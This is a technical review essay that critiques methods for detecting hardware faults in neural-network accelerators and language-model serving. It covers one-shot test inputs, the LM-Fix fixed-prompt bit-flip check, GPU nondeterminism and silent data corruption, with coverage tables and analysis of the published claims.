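*Few-Shot Testing* shows how narrow the range of usable alarm thresholds may be. Its method, which came later, is also meant to work for networks with few output classes. It stores a mean and a variance for each pixel and draws the test image from them. The search makes the healthy network's scores as close together as possible, and the test raises an alarm when the spread of the tested network's scores exceeds the healthy value plus an offset. For DenseNet-201, an image classifier with 201 layers, an offset of 0.040 detected every noisy network, 0.050 detected 93.5% and 0.054 detected only 5.8%. If normal variation widened the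 spread by 0.054, a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms would miss nearly all of these networks.

Manufacturing variation is a larger problem than reading noise. Ahmed and Tahoori count it as a fault. Their one-shot test detected every classifier whose weights had random errors at a noise scale of 0.01 (roughly 1% of each weight). If ordinary manufacturing produces errors that large, the test as designed would reject every chip.

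A tester could avoid this problem by first checking that a newly programmed chip is accurate enough, then recording that chip's own μ and σ as its reference. The general formula for D works with any such pair. The reference would then include the chip's fixed errors, and the threshold would only need to allow for reading noise and acceptable drift. Ahmed and Tahoori did not test this version.

### Coverage in the simulations

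Ahmed and Tahoori ran the one-shot test on eight networks with 8-bit weights. Six classify ImageNet photographs, and of these DenseNet-201 has the most layers. The other two do segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel. U-Net segments brain scans, and DeepLab-V3 segments everyday photographs.

They simulated two kinds of variation, one proportional to the size of each weight and one independent of it, and two kinds of fault. Bit flips represent faults in chips that spread each weight over eight two-state devices. What they call level flips, which replace some weights with random values between −127 and 127, represent faults in chips that store a whole weight in one many-state device. They simulated 1,000 faulty chips for each network and each level of severity.

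The paper claims that the test consistently achieves 100% coverage. This is true for variation, apart from a single missed case in U-Net, and for both kinds of fault at the highest rate, 0.1%. At the lowest rate, 0.02%, the test missed some faulty chips:

| Network | Bit flips | Level flips |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
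| DenseNet-201 | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| U-Net | 100% | 99.9% |
| DeepLab-V3 | 100% | 100% |

Even a detection rate of 100% leaves some uncertainty. As with random test inputs, if M independent runs produce no miss, the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/M, or 0.3% for M = 1,000. ResNet-18 with bit flips had 14 misses, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.2%.

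These bounds apply only to faults drawn in the same way as the simulated ones. ResNet-18 has 11.7 million weights, or about 94 million bits, so the lowest rate tested, 0.02%, means almost 19,000 flipped bits. A single flip is far harder to detect. If the errors in the scores are small and independent, average D grows at least in proportion to the number of flips, so one random flip would give an average D at most about 1/19,000 of the value at that rate.

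Faults confined to a small part of the network are also harder to detect. Ahmed and Tahoori damaged every layer in most of their experiments, but in *Few-Shot Testing* they also damaged only some layers of four smaller classifiers. With noise in 10% of the layers, coverage was 88.8% for ResNet-20 and at least 96% for the other three networks. Ahmed and Tahoori also found that the test detected every faulty network whose accuracy had fallen by 1% to 2%, but missed up to 5% of those whose accuracy had fallen by half a percent or less.

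### The comparison with larger test sets

Ahmed and Tahoori compare the one-shot test with four earlier methods. One retrains the network to react to specially marked images. Another, RRAMedy, uses adversarial images. Luo and colleagues' method chooses inputs so that as many weights as possible affect the output. Ahmed and Tahoori's own 2022 method uses gradients to pick training images.

| Method | Test inputs | Storage for inputs (MB) | Coverage listed |
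|---|---|---|---|
| Marked images | 10,000 | 245.8 | 99.27% |
| RRAMedy | 1,024 | 234.4 | 98% |
| Luo and colleagues | 10–50 | 0.154 | 76% or 84% |
| Gradient ranking (2022) | 16–64 | 0.197 | 100% |
| One-shot test | 1 | 0.012 | 100% |

The coverage column mixes results from different papers, with different faults and networks. The figures for Luo's method match the shares of weights that 30 artificial images or 30 training images tested in the CIFAR-10 network, so they don't appear to be fault coverage. The claim that the one-shot test improves fault coverage by up to 24% seems to come from subtracting the 76% from 100%.

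The 2022 method had already reached 100%, so the clearest gain over it is the smaller number of inputs. The single input also saves storage, but the amount depends on image size. The 0.012 MB figure is for a CIFAR-10 image with 32-bit pixel values, and an ImageNet image in the same format takes about 0.6 MB. CIFAR-10 is also an awkward choice for this comparison because it has only ten classes, and Ahmed and Tahoori recommend at least 20 for a reliable mean and standard deviation.

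Serlis and colleagues report 93% coverage for RRAMedy with 1,100 images, instead of 98% with 1,024. They estimate that a crossbar chip takes 100 microseconds per image, so RRAMedy's 1,100 images take about 0.11 seconds. On a device that must stop working while it tests itself, the time saved is a good reason to use one input, even if a larger set would catch a few more faults.

### What the mean and spread leave out

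The one-shot test reduces all the scores to their mean and variance, and very different outputs can have the same mean and variance. Suppose a healthy network with three classes gives scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, which have mean 0 and variance 1. If a fault swaps the first and last scores, the predicted class changes but D stays at zero. Comparing either the labels or the individual scores would catch this fault.

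An exact swap is unlikely, but random errors also partly cancel in the mean and spread. Suppose a fault shifts each of 1,000 scores, typically by 0.1. The formula above then gives an average D of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, below the 10⁻⁴ threshold, although a tester comparing individual scores would see many changes of 0.1 or more.

The summary saves little storage for a classifier. A thousand reference scores take 4,000 bytes in FP32, less than 1% of the space an ImageNet test image takes, so the chip could easily store them and compare each one. The saving is larger for segmentation, because the network outputs scores for every pixel.

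The test can also raise an alarm for a harmless change. In a simple 20-layer ReLU network without biases, lowering every weight by 1% multiplies all the scores by 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Their order stays the same, so every image keeps its label. But D rises to about 0.035, hundreds of times the 10⁻⁴ threshold.

### Accepting imperfect chips

A manufacturer may accept a chip that differs from the ideal network as long as it is accurate enough. Saha, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing of Compute-in-Memory Based CNNs Using Probabilistic Test Acceptance Limits*, test for this directly. They show a simulated chip random labelled images one at a time. After t images, of which it has classified a share p̂ correctly, they calculate the range

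p̂ ± k · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/t)

where k sets the level of confidence. The test continues until the whole range lies above or below the required accuracy. With k = 2.5 and a requirement of 86.7%, a chip with 80% accuracy typically fails after roughly 220 images. For a chip at 86%, the formula asks for about 15,000 images, more than the 10,000 in the test set, so that chip has to go through all of them.

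The team also tried a fixed order of images, chosen to estimate accuracy quickly. At the setting they recommend, this version needed between 333 and 1,162 images on average. In each experiment, it wrongly accepted at most one of 1,000 chips and wrongly rejected at most two. It uses many more images than the one-shot test, but it tests whether a chip is good enough to sell, and the researchers measured both kinds of error.

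Reducing the number of inputs is also difficult for networks that generate images. Saha, Rasul and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing of Compute-in-Memory GANs Using Backpropagation-Guided Test Compaction*, simulated chips whose weights varied with a standard deviation of 30%, far above the 1% that the one-shot test flags. They judged each chip by a standard score for the quality and variety of its images. With 500 chosen inputs and a typical mix of variation, the test wrongly accepted 0.4% to 5.2% of chips, depending on the required score. Running the full set of 10,000 inputs on only the borderline chips kept wrong acceptances below 1%, and the procedure was up to 7.26 times faster than giving every chip the full test.

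The type of variation also mattered in these simulations. When half the variation was an error shared by every device on a chip, the worst chip's picture score was 1.0, the lowest possible. With the same total variation but independent errors in each device, the worst chip scored 4.66. Ahmed and Tahoori drew each weight's error independently, so their coverage figures don't measure how well the one-shot test detects shared errors.

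### Do the simulated faults match real ones?

Ahmed and Tahoori changed weights in software and did not simulate the circuits around them. Serlis and colleagues, who criticise tests like this for relying on "abstract and unrealistic fault models", simulated the circuit of a column of eight cells. They added one electrical defect at a time, such as a broken connection or a short circuit, with resistances from 10 ohms to 5 million ohms. They counted a defect as detected if it changed the converter's digital output by at least one step.

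Whether a defect showed up depended on the inputs and weights of the faulty cell and its neighbours. Some shorts on the wire that switches a cell on never changed the output, because the driver circuit was strong enough to hold the voltage steady. An image-based test would miss these shorts too, but they do no immediate harm to the network. The best set of three patterns detected 85% of the defects.

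The converters can also fail, and their faults behave differently from wrong weights. Serlis, Xun and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Array and ADC Structural Test for RRAM-based Multiply-and-Accumulate Circuits*, found one defect that made a converter give the same output over a wide range of low inputs, and another that appeared mainly at high inputs. A single test image might not produce the current at which a particular converter gives a wrong output.

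For defects in the cells alone, they report that two patterns reach 95% coverage in 0.016 seconds on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. They list 94% coverage for the test in *Built-In Functional Testing of Analog In-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Das and Kandasamy, 2022). That test uses pseudorandom and structured patterns and takes 4,000 runs in this comparison. The two figures cover different sets of faults, so the one-point difference means little. The pattern test needs direct control over each column's inputs, whereas the one-shot test only needs to run the network.

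Some measurements exist on physical chips, but none are of the one-shot test. *OTTER* (2026) built a 15-by-15 memristor crossbar and compared the current in each column with the ideal digital result. Yousuf, Hoskins and colleagues (2025), in *Layer ensemble averaging for fault tolerance in memristive neural networks*, raised a defective network's average accuracy from 61% to 72%, within 1% of the software version, by averaging three hardware copies of each layer. Defects that lower accuracy by about 11 points are much more severe than the subtle deviations in Ahmed and Tahoori's simulations, and a test with a single well-chosen image would probably detect them.

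The closest hardware test of a small input set is for spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. *Compact Functional Testing for Neuromorphic Computing Circuits* ranks ordinary samples by how close the network is to misclassifying them. About ten of the highest-ranked samples detected nearly all faults that reduced accuracy. The researchers demonstrated the method in simulation and on a physical chip.

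## A fixed prompt that checks a language model's weights

Unlike an analogue chip, a digital chip often gives exactly the same output for the same input. When it does, a tester can treat a change in even one bit of the output as a fault. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check language models with a single fixed prompt.

### Running the check

Before the model goes into service, the operator runs the test prompt on a sound copy and stores a tensor from the end of the network as the reference. Each later check has four steps:

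1. The model answers a user's prompt, and the server holds the answer back.
2. The model runs on the test prompt and generates one token.
3. The program captures the tensor from the end of the network, just before the model picks that token.
4. If the tensor matches the reference exactly, the server releases the answer. Otherwise the program repairs the weights, and the model answers the user again.

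The check runs after the model answers, so a corrupted weight that affected the answer is normally still in memory during the check. Operators can also run the check every few minutes. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals are safe against Rowhammer, because Lin and colleagues needed about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip. Radiation can flip a bit at any time, so with a check every five minutes, a flip could affect up to five minutes of answers.

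The captured tensor is much more sensitive than the token, just as logits are more sensitive than a classifier's label.

Tahmasivand and colleagues report that detection needs less than 1 kilobyte of memory. A full set of logits for Llama 3.2 would take about a quarter of a megabyte even in a 16-bit format, so they presumably store a hash or some other summary, although they don't describe one. A hash works well for exact comparison but can't allow a tolerance, because two tensors that differ in one bit have unrelated hashes.

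To repair the model, LM-Fix clears the cache, finds the damaged layer, narrows the location of the damage to certain rows and columns of the layer's weight matrix, and solves linear equations for the original weights. The repair needs stored data equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory and was over 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

### Why one prompt reaches most of the weights

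A language model looks up a row of numbers for each token in the prompt, then passes these rows through its layers, where most of the weights sit in large matrices. Each matrix multiplies every row, so every weight in it is used for every token. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses the standard estimate of two operations per weight per token, a multiplication and an addition. By this estimate, a model with three billion weights performs 1.2 trillion operations on a 200-token prompt.

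Recent language models mostly replace ReLU with smoother functions that seldom give exactly zero, so more of their weights affect the output for a given input than in the image classifiers that Luo and colleagues tested.

A single token still leaves many bit flips undetected, because later rounding may erase the error. Each extra token multiplies the weight by a different number, which gives the error another chance to survive the rounding.

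A one-token prompt also cannot reveal ordinary changes in about an eighth of the weights in each layer of Llama 3.2 3B. In the attention step, these weights compute how much information each token takes from itself and from each token before it. The shares add up to 1, so when the prompt has only one token, its share is 1 regardless of the weights.

### Coverage in ten models

Tahmasivand and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and number format on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. They injected 500,000 random single bit flips into each, one at a time. These are the results for seven of the ten, where FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format:

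| Model and format | 1 token | 10 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Added time, 200 tokens | Added time, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, FP32 | 47.6% | 84.4% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 7.7% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, FP16 | 25.7% | 73.7% | 95.1% | 98.8% | 2.3% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, FP8 | 8.05% | 68.4% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Phi 4 mini, 8-bit integer | 34.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
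| Llama 3.1 8B, BF16 | 18.9% | 69.1% | 93.6% | 98.1% | 4.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, FP16 | 24.3% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| QwQ 30B, FP8 | 9.56% | 72.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 2.8% | 9.2% |

The abstract of *LM-Fix* claims detection of more than 94% of single bit flips. At 200 tokens, the length that Tahmasivand and colleagues recommend, coverage was only 91.1% to 93.7% for five of the ten models. The claim may be based on the average over all ten, which is 94.7%. They also mention "over 98%" at this length, but only Phi 4 mini reached it.

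With 500,000 flips per model, the sampling error at 200 tokens is below a tenth of a percentage point. The choice of prompt is a larger uncertainty. Tahmasivand and colleagues don't report comparing different prompts of the same length, so we don't know how much coverage depends on the prompt's text.

Some flips are much easier to detect than others. In the FP8 version of Llama 3.2 3B, one token detected 8.05% of flips, 40 tokens detected 88.2%, and 200 detected 97.1%. If every flip had the same 8.05% chance of showing up on each token, 40 tokens would have detected 96.5% and 200 practically all. The remaining flips show up on few tokens, so finding them takes a much longer prompt. Going from 200 tokens to 1,000 cut the share of flips missed from 2.9% to 0.8%. In QwQ, coverage rose only from 97.2% at 600 tokens to 97.5% at 1,000.

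Llama 3.2 3B is the only model that appears in two formats. The FP8 version had lower coverage than the FP16 version with one or ten tokens, but higher coverage from 40 tokens on. This is probably because coarse 8-bit rounding hides a small error on any one token, but FP8 weights lack the very low fraction bits whose flips would stay hidden on almost every token. The high coverage of Phi 4 mini also fits this explanation, because flipping the lowest bit of an 8-bit integer changes the weight by a full step, however small the weight is, whereas in a floating-point format the change shrinks with the weight.

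The test adds little time because the model can process all the tokens of the test prompt in one pass. Generating a 200-token answer takes 200 sequential passes through the network, so one more would add 0.5%, which is the measured figure for most models with a one-token prompt. For Llama 3.2 3B in FP8, the added time rises to 8.9% with a 1,000-token prompt.

Tahmasivand and colleagues call these percentages a worst case, but they timed answers of up to 200 tokens. A 20-token answer takes roughly a tenth as long to generate, so a check that adds 2.2% to the time for a long answer would add around 20% for a short one. A service that gives short answers would do better to run the check every few minutes than after every prompt.

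### Several flips at once

When Tahmasivand and colleagues injected more than one flip, coverage rose in every model and came close to 100%. This is expected if flips are independent and their effects don't cancel. The 200-token prompt misses 8.9% of single flips in Llama 2 13B, the worst of the ten results. Under those assumptions, it would miss two flips together 0.8% of the time and three flips 0.07% of the time.

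They also ran two published attacks on the FP8 version of Llama 3.2 3B, with 5, 10, 20 and 25 chosen flips, and the test detected every one. Five random flips in that model would all go undetected by a 200-token prompt only about once in 50 million trials, so perfect detection was expected. The result is weak evidence that the test would catch an attacker who knows the prompt and looks for flips that don't change the model's output on it.

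### The flips that the test missed

Most of the undetected flips were in the low-order bits of the weights. Tahmasivand and colleagues call them "Silent Safe Bit-Flips" and support the word "safe" by measuring perplexity. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln P(xᵢ))

where P(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower value. The undetected flips caused no meaningful change in it.

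For most low-order flips, the conclusion is probably right. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of an FP32 weight changes it by about one part in ten million. If the output tensor is still identical after 200 tokens, rounding has erased the error on all of them and will probably erase it on most other text. The argument is weaker for FP8. In the common variant with three fraction bits, flipping the lowest one changes a weight by 7% to 12%.

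Perplexity adds less support than it seems to because it averages over all the tokens in a text. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens and a perplexity of 10, and a flip lowers the probability of one correct token from 0.5 to 0.0001. The model will now almost certainly get that token wrong, but its perplexity rises only to 10.0085. In their training experiments, Tyagi and colleagues counted perplexity as unchanged if it stayed within 1% of normal. Eleven such errors would stay within that limit, and the harm could be serious if the tokens were digits in a calculation or a name in a legal document. Tyagi and colleagues also warn that models with similar perplexity can differ substantially on practical tasks.

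*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) gives another example of an average that can be insensitive to faults. The experiment trained a small language model while flipping bits in the inputs to its arithmetic. Only flips in exponent bits measurably changed the average loss (the logarithm of perplexity), and even sign-bit flips had no noticeable effect. According to *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), earlier fault studies of language models measured overall rates of error or change, but not the fraction of changes that were harmful. A better check of the flips that did not measurably change the loss would compare the model's answers one by one on tasks with known solutions.

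### Weights that the prompt may not reach

The test also misses a flip if the prompt never uses the affected weight, whichever bit flipped, even the top exponent bit. Tahmasivand and colleagues do not examine this possibility, so the analysis here is based on how language models are built.

The embedding table, which holds a starting row of weights for each token, is the clearest example of weights that a fixed prompt can miss. The model reads only the rows for tokens in the prompt, so a 1,000-token prompt uses at most 1,000 of the 128,256 rows in Llama 3.1 8B. Flips in the other rows can't affect the result. For example, neither an English test prompt nor perplexity on English text will reveal a flip in the row for a common Thai word.

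The published coverage figure probably doesn't account for this problem. The embedding table holds about 6.5% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B. If the 500,000 flips had been spread evenly over all the weights, at least 6.4% would have been in unused rows, so coverage would have been at most about 93.6%. The reported coverage with 1,000 tokens is 98.1%, so the injections must have left out most or all of the table.

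Llama 3.2 3B uses the same table again at the output, where it multiplies every row to compute the logits. A test would reach the whole table there if it compared all the logits, but not if it captured the tensor one step earlier. Tahmasivand and colleagues describe the captured tensor both as the output of the last Transformer layer and as the output of the final linear layer, so it is unclear whether their test reaches the whole table.

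The number of tokens captured also matters. Only the last token's row determines the next token, and Huang and colleagues treat processing that token as a separate step after the pass over the prompt. In earlier layers, an error in any token's row can still reach the last row through attention. But no attention follows the last layer's final matrices, so a test that captured only the last row would check those matrices on just one token, however long the prompt was. Those matrices hold about 3% of the layer weights in Llama 3.2 3B. The FP8 version missed only 0.8% of flips with 1,000 tokens, which suggests that LM-Fix captures every token's row.

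A fixed prompt can miss more of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model, and none of the ten tested models is of this type. Suppose a layer has 128 experts and its router sends each token to eight of them. If the router spread tokens evenly, the probability that a 40-token prompt never used a given expert would be (1 − 8/128)^40, or about 7.6%. With 200 tokens, it would be negligible. Real routers are uneven, and Huang and colleagues found most experts idle in two tasks, so even a long prompt could leave most experts untested if it covers a single subject. The tester can fix this by recording which experts the router picks and adding varied text until every expert in every layer has processed several tokens. A text prompt also cannot test the part of a multimodal model that processes images.

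Some errors occur outside the weights. While a model writes, it keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and servers often share these results between requests that begin with the same text. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* points out that every run of the model reads the same weights, but a flipped bit in a shared block of this cache affects only requests that begin with the matching text. The test prompt begins with different text, so it would miss the error.

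The same kind of sharing could stop the test from working. A server would likely cache a prompt that it runs repeatedly. If it reuses the stored results from an earlier check, it skips most of the calculation and doesn't use most of the weights. An operator therefore needs to turn off cache reuse for the test prompt.

### When a healthy model gives different bits

Exact comparison also raises a false alarm if a healthy model's output changes, as it can when the order of additions changes. These differences are larger in BF16 than in FP32 because BF16 numbers are further apart, with a gap of about 0.0078 near 1. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.

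On a GPU, the order of additions often depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then combine the partial results. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this dependence on batch size as the main reason why language model services give different answers to the same prompt. The company asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

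The logits may have differed even though those 102 tokens were identical, and LM-Fix would raise an alarm if a single bit changed. Its single-token check is therefore much more sensitive to changes in summation order than the text of an answer is.

Calculating in FP32 reduces the variation in answers but does not solve this problem. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The accuracy of one reasoning model on competition maths problems varied with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and did not vary in FP32. But FP32 sums can still differ in their last bits when the order of addition changes, and an exact comparison would detect that difference.

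Cankaya found that repeated runs gave bit-identical outputs as long as the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size were all fixed. Two separate A100 cards gave the same bits, so one reference output can serve a whole group of identical machines. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. With prompts above about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the pass over the prompt, but a 200-token test prompt is far too short to benefit.

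A software update can have a larger effect than a bit flip. Updating CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, though updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100. An operator who updates the software has to record a new reference, and should check the stored weights against a hash before doing so.

A model's output can sometimes vary between runs even when everything is fixed. Thinking Machines and *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) both state that the GPU programs used to run language models add numbers in a predictable order. However, Cankaya found some programs that do not, in certain models with integer weights, where cores add their results in the order they finish. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports variation between repeated runs on an H100 GPU with the default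 attention software, even though the model handled only one request at a time. In one run, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single step in BF16, and this reversed the order of two tokens. The variation disappeared when that software was switched off. The statements from Thinking Machines and *LLM-42* are therefore a good guide to typical systems, but an operator has to test each installation.

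### Making the check repeatable

One solution is to use GPU programs that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers in the Thinking Machines experiment were identical. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, documents such a mode for recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware in *Batch Invariance*.

The programs that make output repeatable are slower. In a separate test by Thinking Machines, they increased the time needed to generate 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. Gond and colleagues measured a server that was generating 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of the requests needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower programs, and the rate fell to 415 tokens per second. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a similar loss of speed, up to 52%, for Llama 3 models, and *CoRun* (2026) reports that some operations took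 two to almost six times as long. The slowdown may not be permanent, since Cankaya cites a DeepSeek report that claims minimal overhead for its V4 model.

Other methods keep the ordinary GPU programs but fix the sizes of the arrays those programs process. *CoRun* pads the batch to a constant size while the model generates its answer. Gond and colleagues generate tokens at full speed and then recheck them in groups of fixed size. Qi and colleagues give the protected request the same position and array size every time, whatever else is in the batch. This kept the request's output bit-for-bit identical and added less than 1% to the running time in their main comparison. With ordinary batching, only 52.59% of pairs of runs produced the same text when the other requests changed.

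LM-Fix needs this protection for only one short prompt. The simplest approach is to run the test prompt alone, with the same length and software each time, so that the GPU always adds in the same order. Tahmasivand and colleagues also offer a mode that runs the check alongside users' requests. If the test prompt shares a batch with those requests, the number of users could change its output and cause false alarms. The program that schedules requests can also affect the output. *Vosti* (2026) explains that a server may split a prompt into pieces or reuse part of it from a cache, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists cache reuse among the causes of varying output.

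If the operator can't keep the conditions fixed, the test needs a tolerance. *DiFR* (2025) recommends exact comparison when the model, software and device stay the same, and a statistical comparison otherwise. A tolerance would lower LM-Fix's coverage, but Tahmasivand and colleagues measured coverage only for exact comparison, so the size of the loss is unknown.

They also report no false-alarm rate, so their coverage figures may be too high. If a healthy model sometimes failed the test, some alarms during fault injection would have counted as detections even though the injected flip didn't cause them. There is no sign that this happened, and Cankaya's results suggest that most of these models would produce identical results on repeated runs on a single A100. The 8-bit integer version of Phi 4 mini most needs checking, because it had the highest coverage and Cankaya found unpredictable additions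 only in models with integer weights.

The researchers could easily measure the false-alarm rate by running the same check 500,000 times without injecting any faults. If it never raised an alarm, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about six in a million. Even then, a service that ran the check after each of ten million prompts could have up to about 60 false alarms a day.

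## Arithmetic faults in data-centre chips

A flipped bit in a stored weight stays flipped until the system reloads the weight, so a fixed prompt has many chances to reveal it. But a defective arithmetic circuit can get just one calculation in a billion wrong. The Next Platform gives the example of a processor that computes 2 × 3 as 5 under certain conditions inside the chip and records nothing in the error log. Meta puts the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the kind of bit flips radiation causes, which engineers used to worry about.

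### How a defective chip passes a test

Many defects delay a signal instead of blocking it. Suppose an 8-bit adder computes 127 + 1, which is 01111111 + 00000001 in binary. A carry has to pass through seven positions before the top bit becomes 1. If the last gate in the carry's path is slow, the clock may tick before the carry arrives, and the adder stores 0 instead of 128. The same adder computes 5 + 2 correctly because that sum needs no carry.

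Whether the carry arrives in time also depends on the state of the chip. A lower voltage slows the gates, a higher clock frequency gives them less time, and temperature changes their speed. Heavy work heats the chip and lowers its voltage, so the adder may fail on 127 + 1 only when the chip is busy. A late carry does no harm if the previous calculation left the carry wire at 1. Most tests for defective processors assume that an instruction with the same inputs always gives the same wrong result, which Vavelidou and colleagues found too restrictive.

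Trying every input is impractical. Two 16-bit numbers can form about 4.3 billion pairs, and two 32-bit numbers can form so many that a circuit testing a billion pairs per second would need 585 years. Running a neural network covers many pairs quickly, but each circuit handles only a small fraction of the possible pairs. A 200-token prompt on a model with three billion weights takes about 600 billion multiplications. If a chip divides them evenly among 200,000 multipliers, each one handles 3 million pairs, less than 0.1% of the 16-bit total. Running the same prompt again repeats the same pairs.

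*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from the clusters where ByteDance trains language models. In the company's experience, standard synthetic tests such as long loops of matrix multiplication miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. The researchers tested four GPUs with matrix-multiplication faults in six number formats. All four gave correct results in BF16 and FP16, the usual formats for language models, and wrong ones in FP32, FP64 or both. Two also gave wrong results in 8-bit integers. A BF16 model could easily pass a test prompt on these chips, unless a step such as normalisation used one of the faulty units.

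Another GPU made FP32 errors only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, and the errors were smaller than 0.001. The usual health readings (temperatures, clock frequencies and counts of corrected memory errors) looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs.

Zheng and colleagues also replayed the calculations that had first raised an alarm. The share of replays with a wrong result ranged from one in 100 million to 100%, depending on the GPU. The lowest figure presumably comes from very short calculations, since 100 million replays at one per second would take three years.

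Testing chips thoroughly before use would not solve the problem. Only 25% of ByteDance's cases appeared during testing before deployment. Another 25% appeared in the first two months of use, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. These percentages are rough because they cover only 23 GPUs. The late failures seem to conflict with Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks*, which gives an estimate that about 80% of silent corruptions come from defects present from the start that factory tests missed. Part of the difference may be that ByteDance recorded when a fault first showed up, and a chip can carry a flaw for months before the right calculation exposes it. But Zheng and colleagues found that a GPU's error rate usually rises once errors begin, which suggests wear.

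### Meta's testing programme and the 41% claim

In July 2025, Meta described three ways it looks for silent faults. The first, Fleetscanner, tests a machine while it is out of service for maintenance, such as a firmware upgrade. According to VentureBeat, it runs known input patterns and compares the results with stored references, and any machine that fails is quarantined. This is the same procedure as checking a neural network with a small test set, but applied to a processor's instructions. Fleetscanner takes 45 to 60 days to cover all of Meta's machines.

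Meta (2022) reported more than 68 million of these tests, with a total running time of about 4 billion seconds, or roughly one minute each. The tests still missed faults that arose between maintenance periods, needed other data to trigger them, or appeared when a machine switched operating modes.

Ripple, the second method, runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds on machines doing their normal work, so the tests run at the temperatures and loads of real service. It can cover the fleet in days.

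The third method, Hardware Sentinel, looks for processor cores with an unusual pattern of exceptions, such as crashes, in ordinary programs, without running any tests. It would miss a fault that only ever produces wrong numbers, so it depends on defective cores also causing some visible failures. This is plausible because an arithmetic error can also corrupt a memory address and cause a crash.

Meta claims that Hardware Sentinel "outperforms testing-based methods by 41% across architectures, applications, and data centers", but does not define what the figure measures. It most naturally means that Hardware Sentinel finds 41% more defective machines. If tests found 500 of 1,000 defective machines, Hardware Sentinel would then find 705, or 910 if Meta meant 41 percentage points. The figure could also refer to corrupted results or to incidents in applications.

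Even under the natural reading, the claim omits much of what a tester would want to know. Meta gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't identify the tests in the comparison. It also doesn't report how many machines the tests caught that Hardware Sentinel missed, even though it runs all three methods together, presumably because each finds some faults the others miss. The claim covers Meta's computers in general, so it is not a result about AI chips or about test inputs for neural networks.

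### Incidents during training

A wrong calculation during training can end up in the weights, whereas a wrong answer from a finished model affects one user. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network makes predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient, or how the prediction error would change with each weight. A program called the optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Nobody has reference outputs for a model still in training, so there is nothing obvious to compare it with.

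Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, on 16,000 GPUs. *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Krishnamoorthy and Zorian, 2025) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of the run, 419 of them unexpected, and attributes 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. Meta's training report attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption, about 1.4% of the unexpected total. That is one incident per 144,000 days of GPU time, or nearly 400 years on a single GPU. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that Google estimated one silent data corruption event every week or two for its Gemini models.

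These counts include only cases that somebody noticed and traced to the hardware, which can be hard. ByteDance engineers restarted a training run ten times from the same saved state on the same cluster. The loss, a measure of prediction error, jumped in runs 1 and 2. Runs 3 and 4 were normal, so an engineer who stopped there might have blamed chance. The jumps returned in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, but at different steps, and the engineers eventually found a defective GPU.

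An earlier account, *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, published by the AI company Adept in 2023, recommended making training deterministic, so that a healthy machine always repeats its results exactly, and comparing checksums of the weights and the optimiser's data between machines that hold copies of the same model. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, by Anton Altenbernd and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin, points out that this comparison can miss errors. The machines add their gradients together before each update, so an error in one machine's gradient changes every copy in the same way, and the checksums still match.

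### Amazon's experiments on faulty machines

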